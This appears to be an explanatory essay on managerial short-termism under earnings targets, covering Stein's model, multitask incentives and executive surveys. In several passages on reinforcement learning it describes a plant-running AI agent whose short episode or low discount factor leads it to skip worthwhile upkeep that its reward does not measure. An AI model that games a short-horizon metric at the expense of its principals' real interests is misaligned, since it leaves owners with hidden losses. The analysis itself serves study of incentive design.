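# Managerial short-termism under quarterly earnings pressure, and what it predicts about AI agents rewarded on short-horizon metrics

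## Earnings targets, investment and discounting

Managerial short-termism, or managerial myopia, means giving up an investment worth more than it costs in order to improve results that owners or investors judge sooner. Economists have studied it mostly in listed companies, which shareholders own but hired managers run. Shareholders see little of the managers' daily work, but they regularly see the company's accounts, which in the United States come out every quarter. The worry is that managers will improve the next set of accounts by neglecting work that would benefit the company later. AI researchers have a related worry about software agents trained to raise a score over a short stretch of activity.

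### Profit, forecasts and the share price

The headline figure in a company's accounts is its earnings, or profit, which is its sales during the period minus the costs that accounting rules assign to that period. Earnings per share is this figure divided by the number of shares, so a company that earns $50 million in a quarter and has 100 million shares reports 50 cents. Many US companies publish two versions, one under the country's standard rulebook (Generally Accepted Accounting Principles) and an adjusted one, known as "Street" earnings. Terry (2022), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, notes that investors follow the Street figure more widely and that firms have more discretion over it.

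An earnings target is the profit that investors expect a firm to reach in a period. It is usually the consensus forecast, which data firms calculate as the mean or median of the estimates that analysts at banks and research firms publish before the results come out. The journalist Paul Solman, writing for PBS, called these estimates "very good guesses" by people who spend their days studying a company's prospects. Managers also watch two simpler benchmarks, the profit from the same quarter a year earlier and zero profit.

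The forecast matters because a share's price depends on the future profits that buyers expect. By results day the price already reflects the forecast, so the new information is the difference between the forecast and the actual figure. A company's shares can therefore fall even when its profit rises. The management chapter *It's Not the End of the World* opens with the US supermarket chain Kroger, which in June 2007 reported a 10 percent rise in quarterly profit. Its shares fell 4.7 percent on a day when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose 0.6 percent. Kroger had earned 47 cents a share, and the consensus forecast was 48 cents.

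Reported profits cluster at the target more than chance would produce. Payne and Thomas, in *The Torpedo Effect*, compared 87,870 quarterly results of US firms from 1985 to 2006 with the last forecast any analyst had issued. Of these, 13,570 matched the forecast to the cent and 12,072 beat it by one cent, while only 6,444 fell one cent short. Analysts may cause some of this imbalance, since they usually lower their forecasts as a quarter goes on, which makes them easier to meet. They can't cause all of it, because Terry finds the same bunching in full-year profits measured against forecasts from the start of the year, before any late cuts.

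### What a one-cent miss costs

Many other companies have had experiences like Kroger's. In 1998 Arthur Levitt, then head of the US stock market regulator, described a company that missed its earnings target by a penny and lost more than six percent of its value in one day. McKinsey's *Avoiding the consensus-earnings trap* gives the extreme case of eBay, the online marketplace, whose shares dropped 22 percent after it missed by a penny in early 2005.

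Average falls are much smaller. Payne and Thomas measured each firm's share return over the three days around its announcement, minus the market's return. Firms that missed the forecast by one to three cents lost 1.42 percent on average, while firms that met it or beat it by up to two cents gained 0.14 percent. Almost 40 percent of the firms that narrowly missed did better than the market. McKinsey studied large US companies over seven years and estimated that missing the forecast by 1 percent lowered the share price by about 0.2 percent. Kroger's one-cent miss was roughly 2 percent of its forecast, so McKinsey's average implies a fall of about 0.4 percent. Companies also report news about sales, margins and the outlook on results day, so observers may blame a small miss for a fall that has other causes. The paint maker PPG Industries missed its 2010 forecast by 4 percent, but its shares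 beat the market by 7 percent because investors saw strong sales in nearly all its businesses.

The reaction also varies considerably from quarter to quarter. Butters (2026), in *Market Is Punishing Negative EPS Surprises More Than Average for Q1 Earnings*, reported that S&P 500 companies that missed the consensus in the first quarter of 2026 lost an average of 4.9 percent in the days around the announcement, against a five-year average of 2.9 percent. MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026) put the average loss for the third quarter at only 1.1 percent. These figures cover misses of every size, so they are a poor guide to how far a stock falls after a one-cent miss. In each of the two quarters, 84 percent of the companies that had reported beat the forecast, which shows how unusual a miss has become among large companies.

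Payne and Thomas tested the belief that a narrow miss brings an outsized penalty, the "torpedo effect" of their title, and concluded that there is little evidence for it. Their test was demanding. They sorted results into wide misses, narrow misses, narrow hits and wide hits, and would accept a torpedo effect only if narrow misses drew a more extreme reaction than every other group. Wide misses drew a stronger one. But a manager who is one cent short at the end of a quarter is choosing between just missing and just meeting. Between those two groups, their estimates show a gap of about one percentage point in the share return, after allowing for the size of the surprise and for traits such as company size. For a company worth $4 billion, that is $40 million. Some of the gap may arise because investors infer deeper problems at a firm that couldn't find one more cent, and they may well be right.

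Managers also have a personal stake in meeting forecasts. Terry found that chief executives and finance chiefs whose firms just met the forecast had 3.6 percent higher total pay than those whose firms just missed. They were also 3.6 percentage points less likely to leave the firm within the following year, against an average of 12.3 percent. Terry warns that this does not prove causation, because the two groups of firms may differ in other ways. A manager who sees this pattern could still reasonably conclude that missing a forecast puts their pay and job at risk.

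Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues (2009), in *Making Sense of Cents*, studied firms that narrowly beat the forecast with low-quality earnings, meaning profits lifted by cutting optional spending or adjusting accounting entries. These firms' shares did better in the short term than those of firms that missed with high-quality earnings, but worse later.

### Which cuts raise profit now

A company that is a cent short of its earnings target with two weeks left in the quarter can cut costs more quickly than it can find new customers, and accounting rules determine which cuts help. US companies subtract research and development costs from profit as they incur them, according to KPMG's *Research and development* (2025), although they may spread the cost of some purchased equipment. Terry notes that firms also subtract advertising and most other overheads immediately. An engineer's salary this quarter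 is therefore subtracted in full from this quarter's profit, even if the product will not sell until 2030. The rule-makers reasoned that nobody can tell in advance which research will produce anything.

By contrast, a company records a factory building or machine as an asset at what it cost, then subtracts part of that cost, called depreciation, from profit in each year of its expected working life. A $1 million machine with a life of 20 years lowers profit by $50,000 a year, or $12,500 a quarter. Suppose one manager cancels a $1 million research project due this quarter and another cancels the machine. Both save $1 million in cash, but canceling the research adds $1 million to this quarter's profit, while canceling the machine adds at most $12,500.

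Research spending is also large relative to profit, averaging about 60 percent of it in Terry's sample of mostly large US firms. At a firm with that ratio, cutting research by 5 percent raises profit by 3 percent.

Accountants treat routine maintenance like research and subtract its cost from earnings immediately. A new machine is an asset, but inspecting an old one and replacing its worn parts only keeps it working. (A major rebuild that lengthens a machine's life can count as a new asset.) Maintenance is also an attractive cut for a manager under pressure because outsiders can barely see it. US companies must disclose their total research spending, but they generally don't have to disclose maintenance spending, which is included in operating costs along with wages and electricity. When operating costs fall by $1 million, an investor can't easily tell whether the company cut waste or neglected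 maintenance.

### One upkeep decision

Suppose the company above, which has 100 million shares, is on course to earn 49 cents a share this quarter, while analysts expect 50. Its engineers want to spend $1.0 million now on replacing worn parts at a plant. If they don't, a breakdown will cost the company $1.5 million a year from now. For simplicity, this example treats the breakdown as certain and ignores tax. Skipping the upkeep adds $1.0 million, or one cent a share, to this quarter's profit, so the company meets its target. Many executives admit in surveys that they would give up a worthwhile investment in that position.

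Whether the upkeep is worthwhile depends on what a loss of $1.5 million in a year's time amounts to today. Money now is worth more than the same sum later, because its owner can invest it in the meantime. The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors could earn elsewhere at similar risk, and so the return that they require from the company. The present value of a future sum is the amount that would grow into it at that rate:

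present value = future sum ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the yearly rate and t the number of years. At a 10 percent cost of capital the loss has a present value of 1.5 ÷ 1.10, or $1.36 million. Preventing it costs $1.0 million, so the upkeep makes the company $0.36 million more valuable. It pays, comfortably.

This quarter's profit includes the $1.0 million but none of the $1.36 million. Terry's simplest model, which has two periods, shows the same mismatch for research. In it, the firm's value is today's cash from its products, minus today's research spending, plus next period's cash divided by an interest factor. Today's profit is the first two terms plus some accounting noise, so it leaves out next period's cash.

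Managers often make the comparison in terms of returns, approving an investment only if its return is at least a minimum called the hurdle rate. The upkeep turns $1.0 million into $1.5 million within a year, a return of 50 percent. A manager whose hurdle rate equals the 10 percent cost of capital approves it, but one who requires 60 percent rejects it, and the company loses an investment its shareholders would have wanted.

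The discount rate can also be expressed as a discount factor, γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. A decision maker multiplies a future reward by γ once for each step until it arrives. When the step is a year, γ = 1 ÷ (1 + r), so a rate of 10 percent corresponds to a discount factor of 0.909. The upkeep is worthwhile when γ × 1.5 is greater than 1.0, that is, when γ is above 0.667.

| Yearly discount factor | Equivalent yearly rate | Weight today of the $1.5 million loss | Upkeep at $1.0 million |
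|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 10% | $1.36 million | Do it |
| 0.80 | 25% | $1.20 million | Do it |
| 0.667 | 50% | $1.00 million | Indifferent |
| 0.50 | 100% | $0.75 million | Skip it |

The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of the period it covers as much as on its value. A manager who multiplies by 0.90 for every quarter of delay may seem no more impatient than one who discounts by 10 percent a year, but over four quarters 0.90 compounds to 0.656. That is just under the threshold for doing the upkeep, so the manager skips it.

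The discount factor is also a standard part of reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action at each step and receives a number as its reward. Training then adjusts the agent towards behaviour that earns a larger total, in which later rewards count for less:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and so on. Engineers choose γ, and since a step may last a second or a day, a value close to 1 can still heavily discount rewards that are not far off in time. Suppose an agent runs the plant, takes one step a day and receives the company's cash gains and losses as its reward. With γ at 0.999, a loss one year away keeps about 69 percent of its weight, and the agent does best by paying for the upkeep. With γ at 0.99, the loss keeps less than 3 percent, and the agent does best by skipping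 the upkeep.

A cut-off removes distant losses from the total, whereas discounting only shrinks them. In reinforcement learning, an episode is the stretch of activity over which an agent's rewards are counted, and nothing after its end affects training. Suppose the plant agent's episode lasts six months. Paying for upkeep scores minus $1.0 million and skipping it scores zero, because the breakdown happens after the episode ends. Raising γ does not change this, even at γ = 1, where the agent gives every reward within the episode equal weight. A manager who will have moved to another job in six months, and whose pay depends only on results up to then, has the same incentive to skip upkeep.

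## Why rational managers cut good investments

A manager who will leave before the equipment breaks down has an obvious reason to skip maintenance. But most managers expect to stay longer, and many own shares in the company. Owning shares should make them care about the long term, because a share's price depends on profits for years ahead. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, by Froot, Perold and Stein, describes a manufacturer that announces a plan to spend $100 million on modernizing its plant. The savings start in two years and have a present value of $300 million. If investors understand the plan, the company's market value should rise by $200 million on the announcement. Even shareholders who intend to sell the next day gain, so a manager who cares only about today's share price still has a reason to go ahead.

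The argument fails when investors can't tell what the money is for. Froot and colleagues imagine two companies, A and B, that each consider adding $100 million to the research budget for an eventual gain of $300 million. Investors in Company A know as much about the research as its managers do, and its shares rise. Investors in Company B see only that profit has fallen by $100 million. The cause could be good research or a decline in the existing business, and a sensible investor who can't rule out a decline will pay less for the shares. Company B's managers know that the research is worthwhile but may temporarily lower the share price.

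Three conditions must hold together for rational managers to cut good investments: managers care about the current share price, outsiders are worse than managers at telling useful spending from waste, and the share price responds to a measure of profit that the spending reduces. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, worked out how much good investment a manager gives up under these conditions, without assuming that anyone is irrational.

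### Stein's model

Stein starts from what a company would earn in a year if its managers did nothing to flatter the figure, which he calls natural earnings. They have two parts:

natural earnings = lasting part + noise

The lasting part of earnings changes by a random amount each year, and each change is permanent. For example, a new long-term customer would raise it. The noise is luck that affects only one year, such as a strike or a warm winter. Neither managers nor investors can see the two parts separately.

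The manager can raise this year's earnings by an amount b and pay for it with lower earnings next year. Stein calls this borrowing, although no bank is involved. Skipping the upkeep is an example, because the company gains $1.0 million this year and loses $1.5 million next year. If c(b) is the amount that the company loses next year by borrowing b now, then:

reported earnings = natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

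A manager who wants to borrow a little profit from next year first gives up the least valuable project, one that returns barely more than the cost of capital, r. That first dollar costs 1 + r next year, or $1.10 when r is 10 percent. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager has to give up better projects to get it. If b is the amount borrowed, the last dollar costs c′(b) next year, and the manager's hurdle rate is c′(b) − 1. When the last dollar costs $1.40, the manager is giving up every hidden investment that returns less than 40 percent. The company is worth most when b is zero.

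Investors see reported earnings but not b. To value the shares they need to forecast future earnings, and they do so with a weighted average of past earnings in which recent years count for more. The weight on the latest year is α₀ (alpha-nought). It depends on k, the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the noise:

α₀ = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

When profits mostly bounce around a steady level, k is small and α₀ is close to 0, because one good year is weak evidence that the next will be good. When most changes in profit last, α₀ is close to 1. If k is 0.5, α₀ is also 0.5, so investors put half the weight on the latest year, a quarter on the year before, and so on.

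An extra dollar of earnings this year therefore raises the earnings forecast for every future year by α₀ dollars. The company's market value is the present value of those forecast earnings, so it rises by α₀ ÷ r dollars, or $5 if α₀ is 0.5 and r is 0.10.

The manager owns shares, sells a fraction π of them at this year's price and keeps the rest. (Stein's π is only a label and has nothing to do with circles.) The company pays out all its earnings as dividends, so the manager wants to maximize

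this year's earnings + π × today's price + (1 − π) × next year's earnings ÷ (1 + r)

Earnings after next year drop out because this year's borrowing doesn't affect them. Now suppose the manager borrows one more dollar. This year's earnings rise by $1, and the sale of shares brings in an extra πα₀ ÷ r. Next year's earnings fall by c′(b), but the manager bears only the fraction 1 − π of that loss, and bears it a year later. The manager keeps borrowing until the gain from the last dollar equals its cost:

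1 + πα₀ ÷ r = (1 − π) × c′(b) ÷ (1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's result:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) ÷ (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ ÷ r]

If π is zero, c′(b) equals 1 + r and the manager makes every investment shareholders would want. Any π above zero raises the hurdle rate above the cost of capital.

### The upkeep decision again

With a one-year period, a cost of capital of 10 percent, an α₀ of 0.5 and a manager who sells a tenth of their shares each year, the formula gives 1.10 ÷ 0.90 × 1.5 = 1.83, so the manager's hurdle rate is 83 percent. The upkeep returns 50 percent, so the manager skips it.

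The same answer comes out in dollars. Skipping the upkeep adds $1.0 million to this year's earnings and $5.0 million to the company's market value. The manager sells a tenth of their shares at the higher price, so the price rise counts for $0.5 million, and the total gain is $1.5 million. The breakdown costs $1.5 million next year, or $1.36 million today, of which the manager bears nine-tenths, or $1.23 million. (A manager who owns 1 percent of the company gets 1 percent of each amount, which doesn't change the comparison.)

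The implied discount factor is the one that would lead someone who simply discounted the future to make these choices. For a payoff one year away it is 1 ÷ 1.83, or 0.55, which is below the 0.667 that the upkeep requires. The manager's actual discount factor is 0.909, the same as the shareholders', but the manager has a reason to act less patiently. An outsider who saw only the decisions would think the manager was very impatient.

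| Share of stock sold each year (π) | Weight on latest earnings (α₀) | Hurdle rate | Implied discount factor | Upkeep (returns 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.91 | Do it |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.69 | Do it |
| 0.10 | 0 | 22% | 0.82 | Do it |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 83% | 0.55 | Skip it |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 175% | 0.36 | Skip it |

In the row where α₀ is zero, investors ignore the latest earnings, so the manager can't move the price. The hurdle rate is still 22 percent, because whoever buys the manager's shares takes on part of the cost of a breakdown they don't know is coming. The rest of the distortion comes from the price response and grows quickly. With the other numbers unchanged, the manager starts skipping the upkeep once π passes about 0.057.

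These figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured π directly. Stein leaves open why managers care about today's price. They may want to sell shares, or their pay may depend on the price. The company may need to issue new shares soon, or another company may buy it and force everyone to sell. Large shareholders can also pass on their own concerns. Froot and colleagues point out that a fund manager whose clients review results every quarter may care about the next few months even if the fund keeps its shares for two years, though they concede that statistical evidence for this is hard to find. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large US and Japanese companies, from a 1985 book by James Abegglen and George Stalk, in which US executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. That suggests a higher π in the United States at the time,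 but the survey recorded executives' stated goals rather than actual investment cuts.

The model has no earnings target. The price rises smoothly with profit, so the cent that takes a company from 49 to 50 matters no more than any other. Real prices seem to jump when a company reaches its forecast, by about $40 million for a $4 billion company on Payne and Thomas's estimates. If the manager expects a jump of that size, skipping the upkeep is worth $1.0 million plus a tenth of $40 million, or $5.0 million, against the same cost of $1.23 million. A manager in that position would give up any hidden investment that paid back less than about six times its cost within a year. So Stein's equation probably understates the pressure on a company one cent short of its forecast and overstates it on a company comfortably above.

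### Why the cutting continues when nobody is fooled

Investors can work through the same equation, so they know roughly how much the manager is borrowing. Suppose a company borrows $10 million every year, and the repayment on each extra dollar climbs steadily from $1.10 to $1.83, for a total of $14.7 million. Each year's accounts then contain $10 million of borrowed profit and $14.7 million of repayment for the year before, so reported earnings are $4.7 million lower than if no manager had ever cut investment.

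Investors add $4.7 million to reported earnings to work out natural earnings. They then correctly value the company at $47 million less than it would be worth without the cutting. The cutting deceives nobody, but it leaves every shareholder poorer, including the manager.

Suppose the manager stops cutting investment. Reported profit falls by $10 million this year. Investors can't see the change of policy, so they make their usual correction and conclude that the business has weakened, and the company's value falls by $50 million. The manager loses $10 million of this year's earnings and $5 million on the shares sold, but avoids next year's $14.7 million repayment, which is worth $12 million to the manager today. Stopping would leave the manager $3 million worse off, so the manager keeps cutting.

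This is signal jamming, which means distorting an observable result to influence a judge who infers hidden quality from it, even though the judge expects the distortion. Stein compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Managers and investors would both prefer honest accounts that investors take at face value. But if investors did that, a manager could raise the share price by borrowing a little from future earnings, and would. Stein identifies the mistake in the usual defence of markets as the claim that "since managers can't systematically fool the market, they won't bother trying."

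### Hidden investments go first

The result depends on investors not seeing b. If they learned that the company had skipped its upkeep, they would expect the breakdown and value the company $1.36 million lower. The manager would gain $1.0 million of earnings but lose the full $1.36 million, partly on the shares sold now and partly on the shares kept, and so would order the repairs.

A new factory is therefore a poor thing to cut, because investors can ask why the company canceled it. Stein gives examples of investments that are harder for investors to see. A company might assign extra staff to look after its clients for a year, which builds loyalty but appears in the accounts as higher operating costs. It might also keep prices low to win customers who will find it hard to switch later, in which case a short-sighted manager would charge too much. Froot and colleagues add maintenance, advertising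 and research.

Investors can see when a company cuts its total research spending, but they can't easily judge whether the canceled projects were any good. With maintenance, they usually can't see either the size of the cut or the value of the canceled work. If Stein is right, managers under pressure should cut maintenance before research, at least when the two offer similar returns. This makes the theory harder to test, because researchers work mostly from published accounts, which give the most detail about the investments that managers have least reason to cut.

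Stein also describes a company that may have changed its spending when the accounting changed. In 1980 the chip maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in young technology firms, and by the end of 1984 it had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. Analog kept these stakes on its books at cost, so the young firms' losses didn't reduce its reported profit. In 1985 a new accounting standard required Analog to include the losses, which averaged 18 percent of its profits over the next three years. New investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, then rose to $6.1 million in 1987.

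The case is only suggestive, and Stein treats it that way. Analog's own research budget grew as a share of sales throughout, so the company hadn't turned against research in general. But that spending also lowers profit immediately, and a manager who simply feared lower profit might have cut both.

Larger-scale evidence also suggests that investors' knowledge shapes investment. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2023), in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, used the text of firms' regulatory filings to estimate how long their projects take to pay off. Firms with long-term projects invested more when investors' long-term information improved, and firms with short-term projects invested more when short-term information improved. This is consistent with managers holding back when the share price poorly reflects the value of their projects, but it doesn't show that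 they were inflating earnings.

The equation also implies that pressure differs between companies. At a young biotechnology firm with no product yet, today's loss barely helps predict profits in ten years, so α₀ is small and the manager gains little by improving current earnings. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." A mature company with steady trends has a high α₀ and more pressure. Stein concludes that if a mature company buys the biotechnology firm, its managers may cut the research budget to support the combined profit figure, so the two businesses may be worth more apart. But the mature business can also supply enough cash that the firm doesn't need to sell new shares, which lowers π. The model doesn't settle which effect is larger.

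### Other judges and other fears

Stein's version has become the usual starting point, and Bebchuk and Levit (2019), in *Should Short-Term Shareholders Have Less Rights?*, call it "the canonical Stein Model." Frank Gigler and co-authors later used a related idea to model how often firms should have to report. Other economists changed who judges the manager, or what the judge can see, and some of them reached different predictions.

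In Narayanan (1985), the manager knows something about their own decisions that the employer doesn't, and picks projects that bring quick returns to build a reputation with the employer sooner and earn higher wages in the meantime. This doesn't require a share price, so it could happen at a private company or inside a single division. The plant manager in the upkeep example might skip the repairs to look like a good cost-cutter, even if the company's owners never look at the stock market.

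Narayanan found that this incentive weakens as the manager gains experience, as the contract gets longer and as the company's business gets riskier. The effect of experience is the clearest difference from Stein. In Narayanan's model, employers gradually learn how good a manager is, so after twenty years one good quarter won't change their minds much. In Stein's model, the lasting part of earnings keeps changing, so investors never finish learning and the manager has the same incentive every year. Narayanan's theory therefore predicts the worst cutting among new managers, while Stein's predicts it among managers who expect to sell shares soon, whatever their age. A chief executive close to retirement with a large holding to sell would be a useful test, since Narayanan's theory predicts little cutting and Stein's predicts a lot.

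Risk works in much the same way in the two models. In Stein's, a riskier business has noisier profits and therefore a lower α₀, because a good result might be luck.

*Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) had earlier examined the fear of a hostile takeover, in which a buyer goes directly to the shareholders without the managers' consent. If shareholders know less about the company than its managers do, a temporary dip in earnings can leave the shares underpriced, and a buyer can then acquire the company for less than it is worth. Managers keep profit up to prevent this. The size of the problem depends on what shareholders believe, how much inside information the buyer has, and how badly the managers want to keep control.

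The managers in this earlier model know from the start that their company is good, and they spend money to prove it. Economists call this signaling, and it may have a side benefit, because investors end up better informed about which companies are good. In the 1989 model, managers know no more than investors about the company's prospects, and only their borrowing is secret. Investors learn nothing from the inflated earnings that they wouldn't have learned from uninflated ones, so no benefit offsets the loss.

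Harold Williams, a former chairman of the US stock market regulator, wrote in *Fortune* that takeover threats impose a cost "that cannot be quantified but is real nonetheless," in a passage that the Cato Institute reprinted. Their effect on investment can be roughly estimated. Froot and colleagues report that about 10 percent of the Fortune 500 went through acquisitions in the 1980s that began as hostile, or about 1 percent a year. With π at 0.01 and the other numbers unchanged, Stein's equation gives a hurdle rate of 17 percent, and the manager does the upkeep. Fear of takeover alone would then have stopped only marginal investments at the average large company. Managers at companies that looked like targets had more reason to worry, and so did managers who overestimated the danger.

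### Work that nobody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains the neglect of upkeep without relying on share prices or investors' guesses. Suppose an owner can measure a plant manager's output but not the upkeep, and the manager is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, however the hours are divided. If the owner asks for 30 hours on production and 10 on upkeep, the manager will do that. But if the owner adds even a small bonus for output, an hour of production pays more than an hour of upkeep, and the manager spends the whole week on production.

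Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the owner gets nothing of value without the unmeasured work, the best contract is a fixed wage, even though output is easy to measure. In their example, a bonus for finishing a house on time is easy to write into a contract, but it draws the builder's attention away from careful workmanship, which the homeowner can't measure.

Most jobs are less extreme, and the paper gives a formula for those as well. If measurement is accurate, the best reward for an hour's worth of output is

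value of an hour of production − (hours of upkeep displaced × value of an hour of upkeep)

Suppose an hour of production is worth $100, an hour of upkeep is worth $60, and each extra hour of production displaces half an hour of upkeep. The best reward for an hour of production is then $100 − $30, or $70. If an hour of upkeep is worth $250, the best reward is $100 − $125, or −$25, and the owner would do better to discourage production slightly. Inaccurate measurement shrinks the best reward further, since it makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck. If more production makes upkeep easier, the reward should rise.

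In this theory, the benefits of the neglected work don't have to come later. When a teacher drops discussion to drill pupils for a test, the loss may be immediate. The cause is bad measurement, not a short horizon, although the two often occur together because distant results are hard to measure. The remedies also differ. In Stein's model, shareholders gain if the manager cares less about today's share price. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's, the owner can give upkeep to a separate person who has no output bonus, or let the manager own the machines and so bear the loss if they are neglected.

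They support the point about ownership with evidence from fast food. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid the company at most 10 percent of sales, so they had a strong incentive to sell more, and they lost money if the restaurant deteriorated. Managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit bonus for profit or sales. The theory predicts this pattern, because a manager with a strong sales bonus may neglect a building that someone else owns. But franchising also changes who raises the money and who bears the risk, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measurement.

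*Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a manager who divides effort between increasing sales and improving profit per sale, known as the margin. Investors see both results and use them to judge the manager's ability, but they don't see how the manager divided the effort. The problem is how much weight they give each result. Each result is better evidence of ability when the manager has worked harder at it, just as a pupil's poor French is weak evidence of low ability if the pupil has been studying Spanish. So if investors believe that a company is chasing growth, they react strongly to sales, which gives the manager a reason to chase growth and confirms the belief. A belief that the company is improving its margins would confirm itself in the same way.

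In Aghion and Stein's model, q measures how much effort spent on sales brings in relative to effort spent on margins. A manager who ignored the share price would pursue growth whenever q was above 1 and margins whenever it was below 1. Suppose a manager plans to sell half their shares early, next year's profit counts for 0.9 of this year's, a fifth of any lucky result carries over, and ability varies as much as luck. Under the model's equations, either strategy can then sustain itself when q is between about 0.86 and 1.17, and investors' expectations determine which one the company follows.

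Over time this can produce swings between pursuing growth and cutting costs. A company that begins with excellent growth prospects should shift effort towards costs as it uses those prospects up. Its investors still reward sales, so it waits too long and then switches entirely to cost-cutting. Investors then start rewarding margins, which can set up another late and sudden reversal. Amazon did something similar. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote that the company had spent four years focused single-mindedly on growth and then almost two years lowering costs before it could balance the two. Analysts' reports on the company changed emphasis over the same period. But internet shares collapsed in 2000, and a company that needed cash would have cut its costs regardless of what analysts wrote.

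Aghion and Stein also ask why a company lets its managers sell shares early, a question that arises in all models of this kind because shareholders could forbid the sales and push π to zero. In their model, managers dislike the routine work of maintaining the company's assets, so the company gives them shares to motivate them to do it. Managers sometimes need cash suddenly, and shares they can't sell are worth little to them then, so the company allows early sales and accepts some distortion in return for a stronger incentive. Shares therefore encourage upkeep in this model, whereas in the 1989 model they push managers to skip hidden upkeep.

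### Overspending on what investors can see

Short-term pressure can cause companies to invest too much as well as too little. Bebchuk and Stole (1993), in *Do Short-Term Managerial Objectives Lead to Under- or Over-Investment in Long-Term Projects*, model a manager who cares about the current stock price and vary what investors can observe. When investors can't see how much a company is investing, it invests too little, as in Stein. When they can see the amount but not how productive it is, the company invests too much. Companies with excellent projects have good reason to spend heavily, so investors read heavy spending as a sign of excellent projects, and managers overspend to give that impression.

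The same company could underinvest and overinvest at once. It might skip $1 million of upkeep that nobody outside will notice and announce an expensive new plant it doesn't need. Its total investment might look healthy, or even rise, while it neglected its best opportunities. So a study that finds no fall in total spending can't rule out short-termism. For the same reason, a cut in visible spending might correct earlier excess. Gryglewicz, Mayer and Morellec (2020) also found, in a model with separate short-term and long-term incentives, that investment can be distorted in either direction.

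Pay in shares can also lead managers to underinvest. Narayanan (1996), in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon*, found that managers paid only in cash invest too little in the long term and managers paid only in shares invest too much, while a mix of cash and shares that they can't sell immediately can lead to the right amount. But Stein's managers underinvest even though everything they own is in shares. A board that wanted more long-term investment might therefore follow Narayanan and add shares, but if managers could sell them quickly, Stein's model predicts that this could reduce long-term investment.

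### Jensen's objection

Michael Jensen, a financial economist who defended the takeovers of the 1980s, thought that pressure from share prices was mostly healthy. He believed managers were short-sighted when they owned too few shares and had bonuses tied to accounting profit, or when they misunderstood what moves share prices. A manager who understood the market and wanted a high share price would make every worthwhile investment, knowing that investors look ahead. Jensen saw managers' complaints about pressure as self-serving, since takeovers threatened their freedom to run companies as they liked. In *The Free Cash Flow Theory of Takeovers*, he wrote that the evidence showed takeovers "benefiting shareholders, society, and the corporate form of organization." Thakor (2020), in *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value*, makes the related argument that a short horizon can be good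 for some firms, since managers may prefer long projects in order to extract more from the company.

Jensen and Stein agree that markets are efficient in the sense that prices are right on average. Jensen concluded from this that a manager can't gain by inflating earnings, but Stein's borrowing example shows how a manager can lose by not inflating them. Much of their disagreement about share ownership disappears once we distinguish shares managers must keep from shares they can sell. When π is zero, Stein's manager behaves as Jensen would hope, and owning more shares does no harm. The remaining dispute is a factual one about how much of the current price managers expect to collect and how much of their spending investors can see.

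Jensen also cited John McConnell and Chris Muscarella's finding that share prices usually rose when companies outside the oil industry announced higher capital spending. He took this to mean that investors don't punish long-term investment, so a rational manager has no reason to hold back. Stein accepts that investors aren't short-sighted but rejects the conclusion about managers. If managers approve only projects that clear an 83 percent hurdle, investors can infer that a newly announced $100 million project will return at least $183 million in a year. That has a present value of $167 million, so the company's value should rise by at least $67 million. With a 10 percent hurdle, the announcement would guarantee no gain. So the more good projects managers reject, the more the share price should rise when they announce one.

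Stein's reply is clever, but it fits poorly with the rest of his paper. Announced capital spending is visible, and in his model managers have little reason to apply the inflated hurdle to visible projects. He doesn't need the reply, though, because if the hurdle applies only to hidden spending, share prices on the day of an announcement aren't evidence about the investments he is worried about.

Jensen's other example was start-ups such as the biotechnology company Genentech, which had high share prices while losing money and investing heavily. Stein's answer to this example is stronger, because it follows directly from the equation. Current earnings are a poor guide to such a company's future, so α₀ is low and its managers feel little pressure. Genentech's success fits his model's prediction and doesn't show that managers at a mature manufacturer are free of the problem.

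Evidence from leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, fits both views. Steven Kaplan found that companies cut both costs and investment after these buyouts, compared with other firms. Jensen's followers could say that the new owners had stopped waste, while Stein's could say that some of the canceled spending was worthwhile, including spending recorded as an operating cost. A company that stops charging low prices to win customers will report higher profit margins for a while, and its accounts will look like those of a company that has become more efficient.

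## Research spending around earnings targets

A company's accounts rarely show whether it cut research spending to meet an earnings target or because the research stopped looking promising. *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) addressed this problem by surveying executives. The survey has become a standard reference on short-termism, but some people who cite it claim more than its numbers support.

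### What executives say they would do

In late 2003 the three researchers e-mailed a questionnaire to finance executives, and 267 replied. Another 134 filled in a paper copy that the researchers left on their chairs at a conference in New York. The answers came from 401 companies, and the main results are based on the 312 that said they were publicly listed. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives for 40 to 90 minutes each.

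In one question, executives rated how far they agreed that their company might take each of nine steps, all within accounting rules, if it "might come in below the desired earnings target" near the end of a quarter. The most popular step was "Decrease discretionary spending (e.g. R&D, advertising, maintenance, etc.)", with 79.9 percent of executives at listed companies agreeing and 11.2 percent disagreeing. The next was "Delay starting a new project even if this entails a small sacrifice in value", with 55.3 percent agreeing and 23.5 percent disagreeing.

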